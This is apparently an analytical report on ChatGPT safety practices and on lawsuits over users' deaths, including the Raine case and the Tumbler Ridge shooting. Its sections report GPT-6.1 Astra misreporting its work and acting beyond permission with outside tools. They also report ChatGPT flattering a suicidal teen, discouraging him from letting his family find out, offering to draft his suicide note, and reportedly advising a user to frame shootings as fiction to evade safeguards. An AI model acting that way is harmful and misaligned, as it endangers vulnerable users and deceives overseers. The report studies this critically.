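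The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that the problem was real, but not that the chatbot caused each crisis or how often such crises occur. OpenAI later estimated from a sample that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Times calculated would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT.

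GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less flattering and challenged delusions more often. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that compared the two, said GPT-5 was better at recognising mental-health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

The pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to it. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. ChatGPT had gone wrong in April partly because OpenAI trusted signs that people liked it, so a target like this, though normal for a business, could bring back the same problem.

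### Shorter tests, then a cancelled release

Two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, an earlier model, but now sometimes had less than a week. One called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

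If these sources were right, OpenAI had not kept Held's July 2024 promise to allow more time, and the one-week schedule that the preparedness team did not want to repeat had become fairly normal. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. But they only catch problems that someone has thought to measure, and sycophancy was not yet one of them.

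When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which didn't answer the complaint about time. A former employee told the newsletter that information about safety procedures had been hard to find even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The best evidence that OpenAI later became stricter is its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

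Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

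Jain's explanation fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy update. In May 2025 the company said it used tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to stop a launch, but sixteen months later deception helped stop one. The decision shows that OpenAI's staff can block a capable model because of its behavior, which did not happen with HH.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is less informative about the harms in the lawsuits, because Jain's reasons for it concerned honesty and permission when a model carries out tasks, not flattery or conversations with people in distress. OpenAI could also cancel this model more easily than most. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

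## What do the lawsuits over ChatGPT users' deaths say OpenAI knew?

Families suing OpenAI allege that its software repeatedly detected users' suicidal thoughts, and that its managers knowingly loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. In the leading case, over the death of Adam Raine, the evidence comes mostly from Adam's chats and from documents OpenAI published. This evidence shows that the company could have noticed he was in danger, and that it changed its written rules. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam or expected the new rules to lead to deaths. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

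### The case brought by Adam Raine's parents

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness, and in December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. He was 16 when he died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chats when they searched his devices. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco.

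Their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes many of the chats. After Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone might find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it. Five days before he died, the chatbot offered to draft his suicide note.

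These passages are the strongest evidence in the case because they record what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the parents quoted selectively and left out context, but it does not call the messages inaccurate.

Adam's parents make seven claims. Two are for strict product liability and two are for negligence, and each pair includes one claim about ChatGPT's design and one about missing warnings. The other three are an unfair competition claim, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which seeks damages for what Adam suffered before he died.

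### What the automated flags can show

OpenAI's moderation software scores text and images for signs of self-harm, violence and sexual content. Adam's parents allege in their *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* that it flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT.

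The parents allege that OpenAI's systems recorded all this as it happened, but they don't explain how their lawyers obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's chats through it after his death. Some of their wording fits that explanation, such as the claim that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that nobody had carried one out. If the lawyers produced the scores themselves, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it had on file in April 2025. OpenAI's server logs would show whether it recorded the scores at the time.

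A single flag is also weak evidence, even at the accuracy the parents cite, which is OpenAI's own figure of up to 99.8% for detecting self-harm. If one message in 2,000 concerns self-harm and the tool is right 99.8% of the time, then in a million messages it would catch 499 of the 500 real cases but also flag about 2,000 harmless messages. About four flags in five would be false, so OpenAI could not sensibly have treated each one as an emergency.

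Hundreds of flags on one account are much more convincing than a single flag. False alarms would rarely accumulate like that, and there would be no reason for them to increase month by month. A system that counted flags per person would have identified Adam long before April, even if it counted only messages that scored 90% or higher.

The last image Adam uploaded showed preparations for his death, but his parents say OpenAI's software scored it 0% for self-harm. OpenAI can argue that the software gave no warning that morning, and the parents can reply that software this unreliable is defective.

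The parents' account of the flags doesn't identify any employee who saw them. The New York Times found that OpenAI's investigators were not looking for self-harm at the time, which makes it less likely that anyone did. Their not looking helps the negligence claims, since a careful company might have looked, but it makes it harder to prove that OpenAI's managers knew a particular boy was in danger and let the chats continue.

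### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on self-harm?

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its self-harm rules twice. This allegation is easier to check than the flags because the rules are public.

The oldest of the documents are guidelines from July 2022, which the parents reproduce. Under these guidelines, the people training the model were supposed to have it refuse requests for inappropriate content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". One category was content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". This is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the parents describe. For example, someone who writes that life feels pointless isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm.

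OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. According to the passage the parents quote, ChatGPT should give people with mental-health problems space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and "should not change or quit the conversation". The parents acknowledge that the new rules also prohibited the chatbot from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Sympathetic conversation was still a real change from the flat refusal suggested in the earlier guidelines.

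The first Model Spec's publication date may mean less than the parents suggest. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI described the text as a draft that reflected documents it already used. It said it planned to give the draft to researchers and trainers as guidelines, and to explore how far models could learn from it directly. The publication date therefore doesn't show when trainers began following the mental-health guidance, or that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT that week, as the parents allege. The instructions that trainers received in 2023 and early 2024 would show when the practice changed.

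The second alleged change came on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. The table compares what the parents allege about the rules with the text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

| The parents' allegation | The published text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content | The list doesn't include self-harm, but a separate rule says the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
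| ChatGPT only had to take extra care and try to prevent harm | Both phrases appear, but the self-harm rule is firmer, and its example is a refusal with crisis resources |
| ChatGPT could never change or quit a conversation about mental health | Correct |
| ChatGPT could not ask what a user intended | This ban appears under illicit behaviour, not self-harm |
| OpenAI treated copyright more strictly than suicide | Both rules use "must", and users cannot override either |

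The parents are right about where the self-harm rule appeared, but they overstate its significance, because a ban still applies after it moves to another heading. They also contradict themselves about when the old refusal rule ended, alleging in one passage that OpenAI dropped it in May 2024 and in another that it did so in February 2025.

The plaintiffs also argue that the rules were impossible to follow, because ChatGPT had to keep talking about suicide without reinforcing it. But the Model Spec contains an example of how to do both. In it, a user asks for information about suicide methods, and the chatbot refuses, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening.

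There is also a reasonable safety argument for staying in the conversation. Someone who has just admitted to feeling suicidal may take a change of subject as rejection, and the Model Spec treats changing the subject as a violation. A group of clinicians urged a firmer approach in a September 2025 open letter, which the parents cite. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human and directing the user to people who can help.

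The parents' best criticism is that the rules did not tell ChatGPT what to do about someone who kept returning to suicide over months of conversation. Because OpenAI's safeguards could weaken in long exchanges, the instruction never to leave a conversation was riskiest for the people who talked to the chatbot most. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI explained the February revision as a commitment to customisation, transparency and "intellectual freedom", with guardrails to limit harm. The parents say the real motive was to keep people talking, but nothing in the published rules establishes that.

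ChatGPT's worst replies to Adam broke the rules that were in force. The Model Spec did not permit it to help him with a suicide note or discourage him from letting his family find out. The original complaint relied on this point, describing the Model Specifications as "designed to prevent the very harm" that killed Adam. His parents' lawyers removed those words from the amended complaint and blamed the rules themselves. The change supports a claim of intent, but the lawyers gave up a simpler argument that OpenAI sold a product that did not follow its own instructions.

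### From carelessness to intent

The parents' amended complaint contains the same seven legal claims as the original, in which they had already accused Altman of knowingly rushing GPT-4o's launch. They now also describe the weaker safeguards as a choice OpenAI made to increase use of ChatGPT. According to Dupré, in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*, their side expects to prove that OpenAI made changes that degraded its product's safety "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths".

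To win punitive damages on this basis, the plaintiffs would need evidence of what senior people at OpenAI knew. Most of their evidence so far comes from outside the company or from its own publications.

Press reports support the parents' account of the one-week tests before GPT-4o's launch. The parents also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. This would be important evidence against a senior executive, but they don't give a source.

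OpenAI's own publications are more useful to Adam's parents. They compare two results in the GPT-5 system card, which the company released in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The lower score suggests that a better test would have exposed a serious weakness. But OpenAI published it nearly four months after Adam died, so it doesn't show that the company had the result while he was alive.

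OpenAI admitted on 26 August 2025 that it had "learned over time" about ChatGPT's weakness in long conversations, which proves that it knew by that day. The parents infer that it must have known much earlier, either from testing or soon after the launch, but "over time" could mean anything from a few weeks to several years.

Only one of the main allegations about knowledge refers to unpublished OpenAI data. The parents allege that after May 2024 the company's reports and tests showed a sharp rise in conversations involving self-harm, psychosis and other crises. They claim this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand. They don't quote a report or give a figure. If such reports exist and senior managers read them before February 2025, the case for intent would be much stronger.

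### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It argued that, over Adam's full chat history, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam also told the chatbot that he had shown several risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. In the weeks before he died, he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported. On OpenAI's account, ChatGPT was one influence among many on a boy who was already very ill.

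OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which required a parent's permission for a user his age, prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and barred users from getting around its safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The company says GPT-4o passed mental-health testing before its release. It also relies on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

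The referrals are a serious point in OpenAI's favour, but their number doesn't show what else the replies contained. The parents agree that ChatGPT sometimes provided crisis resources, but allege that it did so in passing and then answered Adam's questions anyway. The number also seems low compared with the parents' count of 377 flagged messages. Even if each of the about 100 referrals answered a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of those messages received none. The two sides may have counted differently, so this comparison is rough.

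The referrals could also hurt OpenAI, because each one suggests that its software had detected a possible crisis. A jury might credit the company for making 100 referrals, or might question why it never tried anything else.

Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is probably OpenAI's best argument on causation, and his parents' own complaint supports it. The complaint quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, before ChatGPT existed. But his parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a vulnerable person can still be a victim of a defective product. OpenAI also had this message, so it is evidence of the danger as well as of an earlier cause.

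The parents' evidence on causation also has gaps. They point out that Adam was sending a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 and more than 300 a day by April, after the February rules appeared. But OpenAI was also updating GPT-4o during those months, and Adam might have used the chatbot more as his condition worsened, whatever the rules were.

The terms of use are a weaker defence. A company that makes a product popular with teenagers can expect some of them to ignore the terms, and a New Mexico judge criticised Meta for a similar argument in August 2026. Self-harm safeguards are also meant to protect users in a suicidal crisis. Adam's breach of the terms could still reduce the damages if a jury decides that he shared responsibility. Section 230 doesn't clearly apply either, because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies.

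According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI also told a federal court, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. That argument is stronger there than it would be in the Raine case, because the Florida dispute is about warning people of what a user might do to them. Adam's parents say OpenAI should have warned families about its product, which is a much more ordinary duty for a manufacturer.

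### The other suits and the coordinated cases

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, 26; and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin filed the other three over psychological harm to themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that two of the five people who died, counting Adam, were minors. Most of these cases therefore won't depend on how OpenAI treats teenagers.

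All eight suits accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without reasonable testing and failing to warn people about its risks. They blame the same features, including ChatGPT's memory of personal details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. The list of features in the lawyers' joint request to the court is almost word for word the one in the original Raine complaint, which some of the same lawyers helped to write, so the eight suits aren't eight independent sources for it. The chats are separate evidence, because each comes from a different person's account. If ChatGPT gave similar replies to people who had nothing else in common, OpenAI would have more trouble blaming their individual circumstances.

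On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He recommended that one judge in San Francisco handle them together. Each family keeps its own case, but the lawyers can share documents and avoid questioning the same OpenAI employees 12 times. In their request, the lawyers predicted "terabytes" of electronic data.

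OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before the next families, so they may have feared losing their lead. Coordination slowed the cases at first. Murphy paused them all until a new judge took over, and barred the two sides from asking the court to settle disputes over documents, though they still had to try to resolve any existing disputes between themselves. His order set no trial date.

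In June 2026, Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of Alice Carrier, making the same seven claims as the Raines (*Carrier v. OpenAI*, 2026). In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a plan for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

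The October suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib could test OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say he had no history of mental-health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months convinced him that life was suffering. Mathias may have hidden earlier distress, but OpenAI would not have the years of recorded suicidal thoughts that it cites in Adam's case. Tech Justice Law expected the suit to join the coordinated cases.

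At least one death case is moving ahead in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had pointed to related cases in state court, but Seeborg ruled that those cases would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. The ruling gives plaintiffs a second way to obtain OpenAI's internal records, on a schedule that California state judges do not control.

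### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which would be about 1.35 million people at the same rate.

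Small errors matter a lot when the event is this rare. Suppose the true share is 0.05%, and OpenAI's method wrongly counts one in every 1,000 other users. The estimate would still be about 0.15%, but two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The method could also miss people who only hint at their plans. Adding up the weekly figures over a year wouldn't give the number of people affected, because some people would be counted many times.

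The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. US government surveys regularly find that more than 1% of adults made a suicide plan in the past year, so a service this large will have many suicidal users whatever its chatbot writes. Some of them may find the conversations helpful. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used versions with different safeguards.

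Altman's own estimate doesn't show how many deaths ChatGPT caused either. In a September 2025 interview that the Raines cite, he said that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. Roughly 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and about a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT, which would give about 1,400. His figure is a guess at how many people who die by suicide had also used the chatbot.

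The October estimate is more useful as evidence of knowledge. OpenAI published it six months after Adam died, so it can't prove what the company knew while he was alive, but records of when staff first tried to measure the problem might. For any death after October 2025, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen suicidal people confiding in ChatGPT, since it had estimated that more than a million did so every week.

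### Safeguards since the Raine lawsuit

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT was supposed to refer suicidal users to a crisis line in their country and suggest a break during very long sessions. The company later added local helplines that users can contact with one click, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. The helplines should make it easier to get help, but Adam's case shows that a person can receive many referrals and keep talking to the chatbot.

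OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The Raines called them superficial because parents have to find and switch them on, and because teenagers could still open accounts without a parent's consent. They also alleged that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. Such an alert might have reached Adam's parents months before he died if they had linked their account to his and the software had recognised the danger.

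The changes to testing deal more directly with the weaknesses in GPT-4o. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI said it would test future models for emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies, as well as for suicide and self-harm. By February 2026 it was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It planned to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Most of the people who died in the first eight cases were adults, so parental controls would not have helped them.

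On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns, and that it could now safely relax most of those limits. He said the company had new tools and had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", but his post gave no test results to support this. He also promised a version that behaved more like what people had enjoyed about GPT-4o. The Raines included the post in their amended complaint.

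## What stays secret, and who decides?

Most documents that chatbot companies hand over in lawsuits stay private because nobody files them in court. Once a lawyer files one, a judge decides whether the public may read it, and the company must justify keeping it sealed. Judges have rejected several of OpenAI's requests for secrecy, most recently over the ChatGPT conversations of the person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. But arbitration and settlements can keep records out of court, and a company's lawyers can influence what its staff write down.

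### The tests for sealing

US courts treat discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, as largely private. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge forbid a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through discovery in a case against it. Federal rules also bar lawyers from filing most discovery material until they use it in the case. A reporter can ask a judge to unseal a court file, but has no similar right to unfiled documents in a law firm's database.

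Federal courts in California and other western states use two tests to decide whether documents filed in a case can stay secret. If a document supports a motion closely connected to the merits, such as a request to decide the case without a trial, the company must give "compelling reasons" for secrecy, backed by specific facts. If it supports a motion in a side dispute, such as one over whose mailboxes to search, the company needs only "good cause", which is much easier to show. The same email from a safety tester could become public or stay secret depending on which motion the lawyers attach it to.

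California's state courts, which are handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases, have their own sealing rules. Before sealing a document, a judge must find that an interest in secrecy outweighs the public's right of access and justifies sealing, and that publicity would probably harm that interest. The judge must also find that the sealing is narrow and that no less restrictive step would protect the interest. The two sides can't seal a document just by agreeing to it. If the plaintiffs want to file a document that the company marked confidential, the company normally has ten days to ask for sealing, or the document goes into the public file. These rules don't cover documents filed with discovery motions.

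Marking a document confidential doesn't guarantee that it will stay sealed. The plaintiff in *In re Upstart Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a case unrelated to chatbots in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, filed exhibits under seal because of a protective order. Third Point, an outside firm, asked the court to keep them sealed, and the court refused. Companies can mark thousands of pages confidential because nobody checks most of the markings until someone wants to file a page.

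### Trade secrets and a dead user's chats

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A chatbot company's training methods can qualify. Character Technologies made a much broader claim when it told Megan Garcia that her son's last messages were trade secrets.

The company's claim to secrecy is weak for a single conversation. Its software had already sent the replies to a 14-year-old, who could have shown them to anyone. A company has a better argument for keeping millions of replies secret, since a rival could use them to copy its model. It could also reasonably object to releasing the hidden instructions behind a character. But neither argument is a reason to keep a mother from reading what her son wrote.

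OpenAI tried the trade-secret argument in a copyright suit that several newspapers brought in New York, asking the court to seal parts of filings that it said contained "proprietary information concerning OpenAI's technology and business". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied both this request and the newspapers' own sealing request. One of the filings contained information about how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, which is closer to a trade secret than a teenager's chat is.

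### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, so companies have a serious reason to protect the chats. Companies also benefit from keeping them secret, because the chats may be the best evidence against the companies.

In the same copyright suit, the newspapers wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she later declined to reconsider because OpenAI had not shown how disclosure would put users' privacy at risk when the data was de-identified and under a protective order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

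Those rulings let the newspapers' lawyers read the chats, but they don't open them to the public. Removing names does little to protect privacy in a suit over one person's death, because readers already know whose chats they are. Families such as the Raines have chosen to publish parts of the record. The strongest remaining privacy claims may belong to living people the user wrote about, such as a sibling or classmate, who have no lawyer in the case.

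### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, including her mother and younger half-brother, and then herself. The public soon learned that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025 and that an automated system had flagged her posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts might point to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

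OpenAI confirmed that it had considered contacting the police. It said it had banned the suspect's account for breaking its rules, but that her activity did not meet its standard for a referral, which is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the company's explanation within two weeks of the attack. The flag, the ban and the lack of a referral are therefore undisputed, but the details of the staff debate come from unnamed sources.

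Reports differ on who decided not to alert anyone. The Journal and Mother Jones (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI's leaders. Fortune (2026), summarising the Journal's story, wrote that the staffers themselves had made it. The difference could affect punitive damages, which depend on whether someone senior was involved.

Sam Altman apologised in April in a letter to a local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. The letter does not show that he knew about the account in 2025. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the shooting.

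#### What the suits seek

Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints in federal court in San Francisco on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs want to hold OpenAI liable for failing to warn the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. The Government of British Columbia (2026) also announced legal action and now accuses the company of negligence.

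The September complaints add the allegation that investigators on OpenAI's safety team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled them with Altman's approval. The plaintiffs allege this only "on information and belief".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public-relations concerns play any part. Kwon was in a position to know, but he has a stake in the answer and gave it in an emailed statement, not under oath. The messages among the dozen employees would be better evidence than either account.

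Even a clear answer would leave causation in dispute. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have changed nothing, while the plaintiffs can reply that police who knew that history would have taken a report of planned violence more seriously.

#### The ruling on the chats

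OpenAI and Altman asked the court to seal all the chat logs the parties had filed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. She found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access, CP24 reported. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because news coverage had already made many of the conversations public.

| Argument for secrecy | Corley's answer |
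|---|---|
| The Canadian police are still investigating | The police had not asked for sealing |
| British Columbia's privacy law protects the material | The reference was vague, and the province opposed sealing |
| The US Stored Communications Act forbids disclosure | OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT |
| Some passages may contain sexual content involving a minor | ChatGPT's replies to a self-described minor are a central issue |
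| Some passages give practical advice on weapons or explosives | These may stay sealed for now |

The plaintiffs, not OpenAI, had asked for the last two restrictions, which shows that plaintiffs don't always want everything published, even when publicity would help their case. Corley's answer on sexual content is the more debatable of the two. Readers can't judge how ChatGPT treated a vulnerable young person if the court blacks out those exchanges, but publishing them spreads disturbing material about someone who may have been a child when she wrote it.

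The ruling on the Stored Communications Act could affect many other cases. Congress passed the act in 1986 to stop companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing them. It has no general exception for subpoenas in civil suits, so if it covered ChatGPT, victims of a violent user could have trouble getting the chats from OpenAI. However, ChatGPT users write to the company's own software rather than to another person, so the comparison with email is awkward. Corley ruled only that OpenAI had not made its case, so the company could try again with a fuller argument.

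She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The two sides must meet within 14 days of the ruling to propose narrow limits for those conversations. Mother Jones had reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later suggested improvements. It also reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar to describe shootings as fictional to get around its safeguards. The release may let readers check whether the chatbot gave that advice, but the exchange about the device could remain sealed.

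The logs won't include what OpenAI's employees wrote to each other. Those messages are harder to get because the company's lawyers helped set its rules for contacting the police and may have joined the discussion.

### When lawyers edit the record

Attorney–client privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold legal advice, doesn't cover business advice just because a lawyer gave it. If an OpenAI lawyer explained whether the company had a legal duty to warn police about a user, that message would probably be privileged, but a lawyer's opinion on whether the user seemed dangerous might not be.

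The clearest recent dispute of this kind concerns social media, not chatbots. In August 2026, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over Instagram and Facebook. They showed the jury an internal chat from July 2023, a few months before they sued. Meta had blacked out parts of it as privileged, and a magistrate judge had accepted some of those redactions. MLex (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled that decision during the trial because the hidden passages contained business advice. Meta's lawyer objected strongly.

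In the chat, members of Instagram's teen wellbeing team complained about changes to slides they were preparing for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive, Max Eulenstein. At least six company lawyers were editing the slides. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw bullying, self-harm and certain other harmful content at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

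Meagan Palatino, a member of the team, guessed that the lawyers wanted no "paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She also copied an in-house lawyer's instruction that the slides should contain "no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam". The instruction is stronger evidence than her guess because it records the lawyer's stated purpose.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that data was removed from one slide. When Meta's lawyer questioned him later, he said the figure appeared on a different slide, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). He also testified that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections Instagram introduced in 2024. If he is right, the executives may have received the warning and acted on it. The final slides would show whether they did.

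Mosseri said the exchange was "all news to me" and denied ever encouraging staff to bring him less information. He told the court it "makes sense" that the people preparing the slides would want them accurate, Michigan Public reported. Law360's *'News To Me'* said the removals were meant to reduce his legal exposure. Wanting accurate slides is a good reason to check a number, but it doesn't explain an instruction about litigation risk.

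George Volichenko, who had worked on Instagram's tools for protecting teenagers, told the same jury that he quit in 2023 after concluding that his team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits, according to MLex (2026). He testified under oath, but his conclusion about the team's purpose is partly opinion.

This testimony shows why outsiders should be careful when interpreting gaps in a company's records. An executive's files may contain no warning because nobody saw a danger, or because lawyers removed the warning before it reached the executive. Punitive damages add to the problem because they depend on what senior people knew, which gives companies a reason to keep bad news from them. The testimony doesn't show that lawyers at Meta, OpenAI or Character.AI edited chatbot safety reports in the same way.

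Leaks can have a similar effect. Mosseri testified that after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the "Facebook Files" in 2021, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and let fewer people at the company see it. One employee in the 2023 chat thought the lawyers were trying to avoid another such leak. When a company restricts its research after a scandal, the engineers who could fix a problem may not learn about it.

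### Arbitration and settlement

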